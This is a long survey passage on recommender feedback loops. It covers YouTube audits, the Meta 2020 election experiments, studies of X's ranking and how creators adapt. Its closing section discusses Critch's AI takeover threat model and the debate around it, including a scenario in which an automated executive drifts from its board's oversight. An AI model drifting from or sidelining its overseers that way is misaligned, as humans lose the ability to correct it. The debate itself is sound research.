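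When a simulated user started with one Far Right item and then chose at random, as a bot might, the share of Far Right recommendations rose from about 13% to about 17% in 20 steps. Far Right items made up 12.5% of the catalogue. But when users chose by taste, they never picked extreme items more often than they would have if choosing the same way from the whole catalogue. On average, the recommender reduced consumption of the extreme topics.

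Both results can be true because an audit records what a recommender offers, while a person's experience also depends on what they choose. Suppose 3 of the 20 videos on a page are extreme. A bot that clicks at random watches an extreme video 15% of the time. A person who finds those videos a tenth as appealing as the rest chooses an extreme video less than 2% of the time. Each choice then affects the next page, so a bot that keeps clicking at random can end up with recommendations that few people see.

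Horta Ribeiro and colleagues present their model as a possible explanation rather than a realistic picture of YouTube. The model assumes that users' tastes are fixed, so it can't test whether recommendations make people more extreme. The model also applies to anything with a small audience, such as videos about Japanese carpentry.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) compared the recommender with real behaviour by training bots on people's viewing histories. The study used 125 histories from a large American panel, recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. Most came from people who watched far-right channels. Four bots watched the same 60 videos from one person's history, so YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in that history. Of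 the other three, one chose the top recommendation in the sidebar, one chose a random recommendation from the sidebar and one chose a random recommendation from the homepage.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than the bot that copied the person. The gap was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to copying what a moderate person watched. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but a few were still on the homepage after 90.

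The experiment by Hosseinmardi and colleagues supports the claim that, in early 2023, following YouTube's recommendations led to less partisan viewing than continuing as the people in the panel had. Their conclusion that users' own preferences matter most is broader than this. The people in the panel had already used YouTube, perhaps for years, so earlier recommendations may have helped form the tastes that the bots copied. The researchers also point out that YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019, that the panel covered only desktop computers, and that the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

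More recent evidence points the same way, although it comes from offline tests. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) compares how often different recommenders suggest items with content warnings, relative to users' own histories. Recommending popular items amplified sensitive content most in one dataset, and recommending random items did so in the other. A personalised recommender amplified it least in both.

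### The dispute over the 2020 election experiments

The largest published experiments on political feeds come from a collaboration between Meta and outside academics during the 2020 American election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one that gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months. The experiment involved about 23,000 users on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw different content, but the researchers found no significant effect on political polarisation.

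*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 23,377 Facebook users from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The researchers kept the algorithm but lowered the scores of posts from sources that shared a user's politics. Like-minded sources supplied 36% of what the treatment group saw, compared with 54% for the control group. The treatment group engaged with like-minded posts less in total, but more often per post seen. None of eight attitudes changed measurably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more (for example, 3 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25).

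Other experiments from the same election had similar results. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports no detectable effects from removing political ads for six weeks before the vote. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports that a cut of about 70% in exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation had no measurable effect on attitudes.

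Nyhan and colleagues write that the academics had the final say over the analysis and that Meta could not block publication. But Meta still ran the feeds. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's news feed around the election, which Guess and colleagues did not report. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) explains that these "break glass" measures were meant to slow the spread of viral content and increase moderation of inflammatory posts.

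The changes matter because Guess and colleagues used Facebook's normal algorithm as their control. They found a 40.9% lower share of untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% between election day and early March 2021. Part of the algorithm's apparent advantage may therefore have come from temporary measures.

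Suppose the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and didn't affect the chronological feed. The drop began on election day, 40 days into the 91-day experiment, so by a rough calculation, the ordinary algorithm's advantage would have been about 32% instead of 40.9%. Even if the drop had applied throughout the experiment, the algorithmic feed would still have come out ahead, by about 22%. The two studies also define untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that the dates don't match exactly and that a surge of election misinformation might have affected their estimate.

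As Bagchi and colleagues note, Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. In a letter about a companion study, González-Bailón and Lazer, who worked on the same project, wrote that the chronological-feed experiment wasn't designed to evaluate news consumption patterns across all 208 million users. They added that the experiment did find that the algorithm affected what people saw, and agreed that more research was essential. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* objects that academics rely on a platform's own classifiers and categories, which makes findings hard to replicate. It also cites the emergency measures as another problem with studies that depend on Meta's data.

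The criticism is strongest against the claim about untrustworthy content, because the emergency changes could affect one feed and not the other. It is weaker against Nyhan and colleagues' results on attitudes, because both of their groups had an algorithmic feed and the emergency changes applied to both. Their comparison is still fair, but it describes Facebook under an unusual ranking. Other researchers can't easily check how unusual the ranking was, since the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes aren't public.

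### What three months with individual users can't show

About 231 million people in the United States used Facebook each month at the time, so Nyhan and colleagues' participants were about one in 10,000. A creator with a million typical American followers would have had around 100 participants among them, only some of whom were in the treatment group, so she had no reason to change what she posted. The experiment could therefore measure how a different feed affects a person while the rest of Facebook stays the same, as in the 1% row of the table on angry posts, but not how Facebook would change if everyone had that feed.

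*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes the same point about Guess and colleagues' experiment. If a ranking algorithm rewards divisive posts, people may write more of them, and those posts can affect even users with a chronological feed. Economists call this a general equilibrium effect. The experiment found that individual users' attitudes barely changed, which is compatible with either a large effect through creators or no such effect.

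Another difficulty is that a person who has used an algorithmic feed for years may already follow different accounts and hold different views because of it, and three months with a new feed need not undo that. One of the researchers behind a later experiment on X told PsyPost that earlier work had only tested what happens when the algorithm is switched off (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, 2026). Her team studied 4,965 American users for seven weeks in the summer of 2023, switching the algorithm on for some who had been using the chronological feed and off for some who had been using the algorithmic one. If the algorithm has lasting effects, switching it off need not reverse the effects of switching it on.

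### Experiments without the platform's help

X lets users choose between the two feeds, so Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could run that experiment independently of the company. But this method can only compare the feeds X offers. To test a ranking of their own, researchers need a way to change the feed after it leaves the platform.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 participants for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. According to the 2024 version of the paper, each time a participant loaded the "For You" feed, the extension intercepted a batch of 35 posts, five of them ads, before they appeared. It sent the text to the researchers' server, where a classifier picked out the political posts and a large language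 model then identified those that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. The server changed the position of those posts according to the participant's group and returned the new order to the browser.

With this method, researchers can choose the treatment without X's permission. If X changes its algorithm partway through, the change reaches both groups, so the comparison stays fair, as it did in Nyhan and colleagues' experiment. But the extension works only in desktop versions of Chrome and Edge, and it can only rearrange what X has already selected.

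The extension also leaves the participant in X's own feedback loop. X still records which posts people like and reply to, and the extension has changed which posts they are likely to notice. The next batch of posts may therefore differ between the groups before the extension reorders it. By the tenth day, the results could reflect both the researchers' reordering and the response of X's recommender to it.

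## What has been observed on real platforms

The feedback loop has four steps: the ranking changes, users respond to the new feed, creators respond to what users do, and the ranking changes again, either because engineers adjust it or because the model retrains on new logs. The best-known cases, from YouTube and Facebook, involve all four steps, but the evidence for them comes mostly from statements by the companies and their staff. Recent studies of X have better data but cover fewer steps.

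### YouTube's switch to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube's recommendations favoured videos that people clicked on. Suppose YouTube shows two videos 100 times each. A misleading one gets 20 clicks, and people watch for half a minute on average. An honest one gets 8 clicks, and people watch for four minutes. Ranking by clicks favours the misleading video, although people spend more time in total watching the honest one (32 minutes, compared with 10).

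Some creators had worked this out. In early 2012, users complained about "reply girls", women who posted video responses to popular videos and gave the responses revealing thumbnails so that YouTube would suggest them alongside the originals. YouTube began to favour watch time that year. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, wrote in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20%, as we would expect if misleading videos were recommended less. In the example, replacing the misleading video with the honest one cuts views by 60% and more than triples watch time.

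Creators' response is harder to establish. Animators, who might spend weeks on a two-minute film, complained that they couldn't compete with people who recorded long commentaries on video games. But gaming was growing anyway, and faster internet connections made long videos easier to watch. Nobody seems to have separated these causes.

According to Goodrow, people sometimes watched a video to the end and regretted it, so YouTube later started to survey viewers and trained a model to predict their answers.

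### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour posts that got friends and family talking to each other. The Wall Street Journal reported the details in September 2021, using internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment thirty.

According to the same documents, Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative, and blamed the algorithm. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best and that his staff felt pressure to make more of them.

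This is good evidence of what these creators thought they were responding to, but weaker evidence of how much they changed. The Polish figure is the party's own estimate, and a party that runs a negative campaign has a reason to blame someone else. Facebook had the posts, so it could have compared parties' posts before and after the change, or pages that lost reach with pages that didn't. The published reporting contains no such comparison.

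Facebook answered that its ranking was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing in some countries for decades before Facebook existed. It also said that people will find ways to exploit any ranking system, and that it had teams working on the problem. Both points could be true even if the 2018 weights made posts angrier. The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that Facebook had later cut the weight of the angry-face reaction in stages, from five times that of a like to zero by September 2020.

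Facebook itself reportedly suggested a way to adapt that did not rely on anger. *The Algorithm Is Your Asshole Boyfriend*, an essay in The Wayfinder, a newsletter about disinformation, recalls a 2018 conference for government press officers. One officer told a Facebook representative that her office's engagement had fallen to a fraction of its level a few months earlier. The representative suggested that she start a Facebook Group, because the new ranking favoured Groups. The story rests on one person's memory.

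### Values and replies on X

Much of the best recent evidence comes from X, where researchers can collect people's feeds with a browser extension. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American users about their values and collected their feeds in September and October 2024. The survey covered 19 values from a standard psychological scale, including tradition, caring and protecting nature.

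A language model then labelled the values that each post expressed. *Whose Values?* (2025) describes how the group had developed these labels using feeds from 281 Americans. The researchers took posts from each user's Following feed, which shows posts from accounts the user follows, and checked which ones X promoted to the For You feed. They call a value amplified if X is more likely to promote posts that express it.

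X amplified posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and held back posts about caring, being dependable and protecting nature. The researchers then compared the order in which X favoured the 19 values with each user's own ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one reverses the other. The table gives an example with two invented users and four of the values, in the order the study found for X.

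| | Order in which X favours it | Alice's order | Bruno's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping society safe | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Tradition | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Protecting nature | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Caring | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Rank correlation with X | | −0.8 | 0.4 |

The real correlations were much weaker. Posts from accounts that participants followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30, and this didn't differ between the parties. The values X amplified had an average correlation of −0.15 with participants' own. The next table shows the results by party and the correlations for posts that participants engaged with in the following 24 hours.

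| Correlation with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values X amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

When the researchers repeated the study, amplification was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. So the mismatch for Democrats seems fairly reliable, but there may be none for Republicans.

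Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. Only 6.8% of engagement events were replies, but X's 2023 code weighted a reply 27 times as much as a like. If all the other events were likes, replies would account for about two thirds of the total weight. With the August 2026 weights, where the ratio is ten to one, they would account for about 42%. A Democrat who argues with posts she dislikes could therefore lead X to show her more of them, even if most of her engagement is liking and reposting posts she agrees with.

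The study did not test that mechanism, and it had little data on replies. Its analysis of individual engagement used 961 events from 149 people, so if 6.8% of the events were replies, there were about 65. The weights X used in autumn 2024 may also have differed from the 2023 ones.

X could also produce a mismatch without learning from a person's replies. In the table above, Alice and Bruno face the same ranking, and it suits Bruno better because of what he values. Epstein and colleagues found some evidence for this kind of explanation too. The posts that got the most engagement across X fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'.

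The paper calls for a causal test, but some popular accounts are less careful. Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, presented as the researchers' own account, calls the extra weight on replies a "smoking gun". Stanford HAI's article claims that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the paper found the opposite for likes and reposts, which were most of the engagement. Epstein was more cautious in an interview for 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), saying that Democrats might reply to opposing posts more often, or that X might just have more right-wing content.

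### X's change to the reply predictor

The day after the study came out, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied that its account was out of date. He agreed that the model that predicts replies had been the largest contributor to ragebait (posts that provoke anger). He wrote that X knew angry replies were causing people to see more ragebait. In July 2026, X therefore multiplied the reply predictor by 15 for posts by friends, which he said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

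Boosting friends' posts can push down a stranger's post without changing its score. In the earlier example of Alice's feed, a stranger's angry post scored 0.195 and a friend's holiday photo scored 0.150. The photo had a 1% chance of a reply, which contributed 0.05 to its score at a weight of 5. Multiplying that contribution by 15 raises it to 0.75 and the photo's score to 0.85, well above the stranger's post. But with the same multiplier, a friend's angry post with a 5% chance of a reply would get 3.75 from replies alone. The change should therefore reduce arguments with strangers more reliably than arguments with friends.

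Bier's post is useful evidence because he had access to X's data and says the loop existed. But he gave no figures beyond "order of magnitude" and did not define ragebait. Neither 404 Media nor Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports an independent check. X did not answer 404 Media's questions. Engadget's writer doubted the claim because his own feed was still full of ragebait, but that is only one feed. A proper check would have to compare similar users' feeds from before and after July.

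### What users say they want

People can hold a value without wanting every post on their feed to express it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) measured users' preferences for individual posts instead. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users rated up to 20 tweets each, in random order. The tweets came from the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them and the ten latest from accounts they followed. For each tweet, users said whether they wanted to see others like it.

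The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. Users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm, so time spent was a poor guide to what people wanted from political posts.

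Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each user's tweets by what that user said they wanted. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mostly by removing tweets from the other side. Tweets attacking the user's own side became rarer, while tweets attacking the other side stayed about as common. So the algorithm doesn't explain all the hostility in people's feeds, because users want some of it.

The YouTube studies described in the last section also point to user demand. But users' choices partly depend on the algorithm, since users tend to follow accounts it has shown them.

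The same problem affects the tweets that Milli and colleagues used as a baseline. Suppose 20% of tweets would be angry if nobody wrote with the algorithm in mind. Writers learn that anger spreads, and the share rises to 30%. If the algorithm's selection is 40% angry, the comparison shows a gap of 10 percentage points, but the full effect is 20. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't detect this kind of change in what people write.

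### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Both of those studies measured what people saw at one time, so they couldn't show whether it changed anyone. The summer 2023 experiment tested this by switching X's algorithm on for some users and off for others. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that 76% of participants had previously used the algorithmic feed, which was the default. The table shows the effect of switching, in percentage points, compared with people who kept the same feed.

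| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Share of top policy priorities that match Republicans' | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Consider investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Hold a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follow any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, though not by a wide margin. For the Trump question, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 10.2 points. None of the effects of switching it off were significant. Neither switch measurably changed which party people supported or how they felt about the two parties.

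The algorithm made conservative posts about 20% more likely to appear and liberal posts about 3% more likely. It cut posts from news organisations by more than half. The political tilt may not be new. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) found that before Twitter became X, its algorithmic feed showed right-leaning accounts more often than users' follows would predict, and left-leaning accounts less often.

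The accounts people follow help explain why switching the algorithm off did so little. People who had just been given the algorithm started following conservative activists, and switching it off doesn't undo those follows. To isolate this effect, Gauthier and colleagues looked at what participants would see in the chronological feed at the end of the study. For people who had been switched to the algorithm, that feed contained about 60% more posts by conservative accounts than for people who had never left the chronological feed. The researchers had feed data from only 599 people at that point, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. But the experiment did measure several successive steps: the algorithm changed what people saw, people changed whom they followed, and those follows changed what they would see later.

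People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more likely to have a degree than those in the other group. Reweighting the sample to allow for this didn't change the results, but unmeasured differences such as personality might still explain part of the contrast between switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off.

Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change in attitudes. Democrats also saw more conservative content, but their views hardly changed. Under biased assimilation, one of the user models from earlier sections, content they disliked should have pushed them further away. The experiment gives little support to the idea that disliked content always repels people, though the sample was too small to test this reliably and seven weeks may be too short.

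Even a small change in recommendations can affect behaviour. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a video platform that serves the average user about 400 videos a day. A week-long campaign changed the ranking of at most one of those 400. Treated users' total time on the platform rose by about 2% that week and their night-time use by nearly 15%, and engagement stayed higher for several weeks. The recommender may have learned from the extra viewing and changed other recommendations, or users may have formed a habit, but we can't tell which from total usage.

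### How creators respond to attention

None of these experiments tracked how creators changed what they made. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) analyses the largest experiment on creators' responses, which took place on Twitter before April 2023 and covered 4.9 million users. Twitter picked some of these users at random and raised the ranking scores of their tweets for two weeks, so more people saw and engaged with them. The researchers then tracked what the boosted users did over the next two weeks.

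Each extra like, retweet or reply led the average user to spend 8.4 more seconds on Twitter over those two weeks. For the most responsive 1% of users, the increase was more than two minutes. Users also wrote more tweets and engaged more with other people's, which gave those people more attention in turn. Mummalaneni and colleagues point out that, like most tests on creators, the experiment can't show what would happen if Twitter boosted everyone.

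Creators seem to care most about the first bit of attention they get. Srinivasan (2023), in *Paying Attention*, examined two billion Reddit posts from 2005 to 2022. When a post reached the top fifth by upvotes (Reddit's version of likes), its author posted 183% more per day over the next month than those whose posts did less well. The figure for a sample of 9,000 TikTok creators was 190%. On Reddit, the first 20 upvotes made a large difference to how much people posted, but the next 200 added relatively little.

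Posts don't become popular at random, so Srinivasan also ran an experiment. Bots added AI-written comments to randomly chosen Reddit posts, and he followed the output of 90,000 people for a week. Three comments led to 15% more posts. Six comments had no effect on average, partly because other users were more likely to vote those comments down or accuse their authors of being bots.

Other estimates are smaller. Srinivasan cites a Facebook experiment, published by Dean Eckles and colleagues in 2016, in which 10% more feedback led people to write 0.7% more posts. Mummalaneni and colleagues cite two smaller experiments on other sites that found no significant effect of peer feedback. Attention probably increases output, but by amounts that vary a lot between people and platforms.

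The experiments support the basic assumption of Yao and colleagues' model of output, that people make more when doing so earns them attention, but they don't test the model's prediction that precise matching reduces output.

### Whether creators change what they make

Creators can also respond by changing what they make, but the evidence for this is weaker. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, studied 7,331 Twitter users and 12.7 million of their tweets. People who got more likes and retweets than usual for expressing outrage tended to express more of it later. A doubling of this feedback was associated with about 2–3% more outrage the next day, a small increase that could build up if repeated. A similar pattern appeared in two experiments with 240 people in total.

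According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, people with politically moderate networks were especially sensitive to likes and shares. Brady and colleagues measured how people respond to their audience, not to a ranking algorithm. Their findings would imply that engagement ranking makes people write angrier posts only if the algorithm also gives outrage a larger audience. Milli and colleagues' results suggest that Twitter's algorithm did this in 2023, but nobody has measured both effects on the same users.

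How platforms display feedback might also contribute to extreme opinions. Konovalova, Le Mens and Schöll (2023), in *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression*, note that most platforms show how many people liked a post but not how many disliked it. Suppose a moderate post pleases 50 readers and annoys 5, while an extreme one pleases 60 and annoys 100. An author who sees only likes will conclude that the extreme post did better. In their simulations, opinions were generally more extreme when authors couldn't see dislikes, and data from Twitter and online experiments supported some of the assumptions behind the simulations.

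Rewards can also make people stick to what they already do. *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?* describes an experiment that gave anonymous Reddit awards to posts by 905 users over two months. The recipients wrote longer posts and posted more often, but experimented less with new content. Yao and colleagues' simulated creators behave somewhat similarly, settling near whatever already works and missing audiences further away.

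Commercial incentives may not always push creators towards the same content. Anna Kerkhof studied several thousand YouTubers after it became easier to put more ad breaks in longer videos, and found that those who could use more of them made content that differed more from other people's. Some payments come from outside the platform. The Wayfinder cites a political creator who said she was offered $2,000 per video for left-leaning content and $36,000 for right-leaning content. If such offers are common, a researcher who saw creators move to the right could easily blame the algorithm by mistake.

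Creators respond to what they believe about the ranking, and those beliefs may be wrong. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (Shim and Jhaver, 2026) reviews research in which some creators said that algorithms favour provocative content and that they had adjusted their own accordingly. Others ask viewers to comment in the hope of more reach, and some think even toxic comments help. If a platform stops rewarding angry replies, creators may therefore change little until they notice.

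Companies also see signs of adaptation in their own tests. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) describes a new thumbnail format that a platform launched in two phases. Before each launch, A/B tests found no significant effect, but results improved afterwards. The company had to guess at the cause. Creators may have redesigned their thumbnails to suit the format. The recommender may also have shown more of the videos that looked good in it, and learned from the extra clicks.

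### The missing link

The table shows which links in the feedback loop each study or case covers. "Measured" means researchers observed the link in data on posts or people, and "reported" means the evidence comes from accounts by companies or creators, including leaked documents.

| | Effect on the feed | Users' response | Creators' response | Later effect on ranking or feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
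| YouTube, 2012 | Reported | Reported | Anecdotes | Reported |
| Facebook, 2018 | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| Epstein and colleagues, X, 2024 | Measured | Engagement measured | Not studied | Inferred from replies and weights |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X, 2023 | Measured | Measured | Not studied | Measured through follows |
| Mummalaneni and colleagues, Twitter, before April 2023 | Set by the experiment | Engagement measured | Amount measured | Not studied |
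| Thumbnail redesign | Set by the platform | Measured in total | Inferred | Inferred |

Mummalaneni and colleagues traced how a change in the ranking affected users and, through them, creators, but they measured how much creators posted, not whether their tweets became angrier or more alike. Their study also ended too early to show how the extra tweets changed the recommender. Gauthier and colleagues studied the loop between users and their feeds, but they had far too few participants to give creators a reason to write differently.

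Some platforms have begun to run experiments on how ranking affects production. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues removed some very popular creators from the recommendations shown to a treatment group of users on a large video platform, to study the effect on production. Hu, Huang and Zhang ran two experiments on a short-video platform. One removed half of small creators' videos from the candidate pool to see how much viewers valued them, and the other tested whether giving small creators more traffic helped them develop. These designs are well suited to measuring how creators respond to exposure. A study of the whole loop would also have to track how users' preferences change and how the recommender changes as it retrains.

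X's change to its reply predictor in July 2026 would make a good test case. X has records of the posts each user saw, the replies they wrote, what the authors posted next and how the retrained model ranked those new posts. It could use these to check whether ragebait fell, whether users replied less to strangers, and whether people who wrote ragebait stopped or found another way to get attention. Outside researchers could follow a panel of users and the accounts in their feeds, but for a direct comparison they would have had to start before July.

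## Whether harm can arise when no part is at fault

Suppose researchers check X's feeds a year from now and find as much ragebait as before the July 2026 change. The engineers meant well, the model predicts replies accurately, writers post what people read, and readers reply to what annoys them. The engineers, writers and readers might all prefer a calmer feed. Some researchers think systems can fail by producing an outcome that no one intends, and that correcting any one part may not change that outcome.

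### How this differs from more familiar failures

An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. For example, a creator who sells a useless cure through her videos makes money at her viewers' expense, and that harm ends if she stops. A badly chosen objective is a different problem. If a platform gives replies too much weight and angry posts spread as a result, the platform can change the weight.

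The problem is harder when each participant would lose by changing alone. Suppose two platforms compete for users' time, and each can favor calm posts or posts that provoke anger. The table uses invented numbers to show how many hours one platform gets.

| | Rival ranks calmly | Rival ranks for anger |
|---|---|---|
| Platform ranks calmly | 50 | 30 |
| Platform ranks for anger | 60 | 45 |

Ranking for anger brings in more hours whatever the rival does, so both platforms do it and get 45 hours each. If both ranked calmly, each would get 50. Suppose an owner who cares about users buys one platform and ranks calmly. Her platform drops to 30 hours and the rival rises to 60, so users still spend two thirds of their time on a feed ranked for anger. If she needs 40 hours to pay her staff, she will have to sell the platform or go back to ranking for anger. A rule requiring both platforms to rank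 calmly would leave each with 50 hours.

Each platform's choice takes some of the other's audience, which economists would describe as two externalities, so the boundary between this case and pollution isn't sharp. The remedy differs in practice, because some users of a reformed platform will move to the other one, whereas reforming a single polluter does remove its smoke.

Nobody disputes that harm can arise when no part is at fault. The 70/30 game left the travel fans with nothing to watch, and in the two-part stability example the links alone caused the drift. People disagree about whether such outcomes would persist if participants could foresee them and talk to each other.

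### Critch's agent-agnostic processes

The best-known version of the argument is about AI and the economy. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) compares certain social processes to a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. It doesn't matter much who walks in front. His argument has roughly six steps.

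1. Some group processes are robust, meaning that they continue when someone disturbs one member.
2. They are also agent-agnostic, meaning that different members can carry out the same step.
3. A process like this probably has a control loop that keeps it on course.
4. Competition to produce is such a loop. Companies that automate their decisions work faster, and the others fall behind, whichever jobs go first.
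5. Automation moves control from people to software, so people lose control as long as the competition continues.
6. Aligning or shutting down one AI system or company is therefore not enough to stop the process, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which they all compete.

Alignment here means getting an AI system to do what the people it works for want.

Critch illustrates this with a story he calls the production web. Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't lose ground. The automated companies trade more and more with each other. They sell people cheap goods, which makes it hard to show in court that they have harmed anyone, and regulators can't follow what they are doing. By the time people realise the companies aren't serving human interests, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Resources that people need but machines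 don't, such as drinking water and farmland, run out.

In other versions, software replaces engineers before managers, or banks and regulators adapt but countries with looser rules grow faster. In the quickest version, automated organisations built on a digital currency go through the same changes within a few years. Every version ends the same way, which explains what "agent-agnostic" means but isn't evidence, because Critch wrote them to end that way. The story also gives too little support for the step from companies that people don't control to companies that let people die.

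The equivalent pressure on a recommendation platform is competition for attention. BuzzFeed seems to describe being under this pressure in its complaint to Facebook about divisive posts. But Facebook later cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, so at least part of the pressure came from a setting that one company controlled.

### Would well-aligned agents let it happen?

Several researchers objected in the comments on Critch's post. Vanessa Kosoy thought the story described ordinary misalignment, since the software was not serving its own users or owners. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked why the shareholders end up with nothing if the software works for them. He argued that competition may force companies to invest nearly everything, but it doesn't determine who gets the proceeds. In his view, an aligned automated chief executive would warn the board about where this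 was heading, and would work as hard to secure food and oxygen as to build factories.

Christiano also thought that looking after people would cost too little to be a serious competitive disadvantage. He estimated that someone who saves 95% of their income while everyone else saves 99% would lose about half their share of the world by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the saving rate, the loss is closer to a third.

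Carl Shulman added that a few governments control most of the world's economic and military power. They are few enough to bargain with each other and rich enough to accept some loss of speed. If their AI advisers were honest, the leaders would know that they were about to die along with everyone else, which is a stronger motive than most international agreements have had.

Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. In his scenario, the automated chief executive at first checks in with the board regularly. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to skip them. The software warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, and the board accepts this. Every board wishes the others would stop, but none can arrange a deal. Critch also warned against treating a number close to 1 as if it were 1, since 0.9999 raised to the millionth power is about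 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. That calculation applies to a company only if small failures compound and nobody corrects them.

Christiano replied that an executive who keeps the board happy while drifting away from what it really wants is a clear case of misalignment, so the remedy is better alignment. Critch thought additional researchers would do more good by working on how companies and countries can reach agreements, and the two didn't settle the matter.

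Part of this dispute is about a word. The rest is about whether a company loses more by keeping people in control than it can sustain. In the example of the two platforms, the new owner lost 15 hours by ranking calmly and could sustain a loss of only 5. If she had lost only 3, she could have continued indefinitely. Christiano expected keeping human values to require only a tiny sacrifice, provided that alignment itself required little. Critch expected small advantages to add up, because people who want to keep their influence will often copy whoever is growing fastest.

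In 2021, Critch's personal estimates were a 10% or higher chance of extinction this century through such a race between two or more cultures, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single system. Shulman thought that reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk. Another commenter tried to construct a case in which nobody has bad intentions, but loyal military AI systems that are poor at bargaining persuade their leaders to make hair-trigger threats. Shulman doubted that leaders would hand over so much control to systems that couldn't forecast the result.

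The objectors' argument depends on agents that can foresee the outcome, tell their owners about it and make deals. A recommender that predicts clicks can do none of this, and most creators see only their own statistics. So the objectors may be right about advanced AI, but their argument offers little reassurance about the platforms described so far.

### Whether complex systems resist control

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the earlier model in which creators pay for quality, made a related argument in 2023. He described deep learning systems as complex adaptive systems, which have many parts that adapt to their environment and to each other. Ecosystems, financial markets and traffic are other examples. Attempts to control such systems often go wrong. For example, a highway built to relieve congestion can attract enough drivers to make it worse.

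Steinhardt argues that feedback can make a system resist a change or overreact to it, and that emergence means nobody can trace a failure to a single component. He also argues that such systems can have emergent goals that none of their members hold. During parts of the COVID-19 pandemic, each infected person infected about one other. People became more careful when cases rose and less careful when cases fell, so many policies had surprisingly little effect. It was as if society had a goal of keeping that number near 1. Steinhardt thinks self-preservation and growth are especially common emergent goals.

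Engineers usually rely on reliability, modularity and redundancy, and he argues that these don't solve the problem.

- Reliability doesn't help much if people react against the measure itself. A government that tests its message carefully and repeats it everywhere may provoke a backlash.
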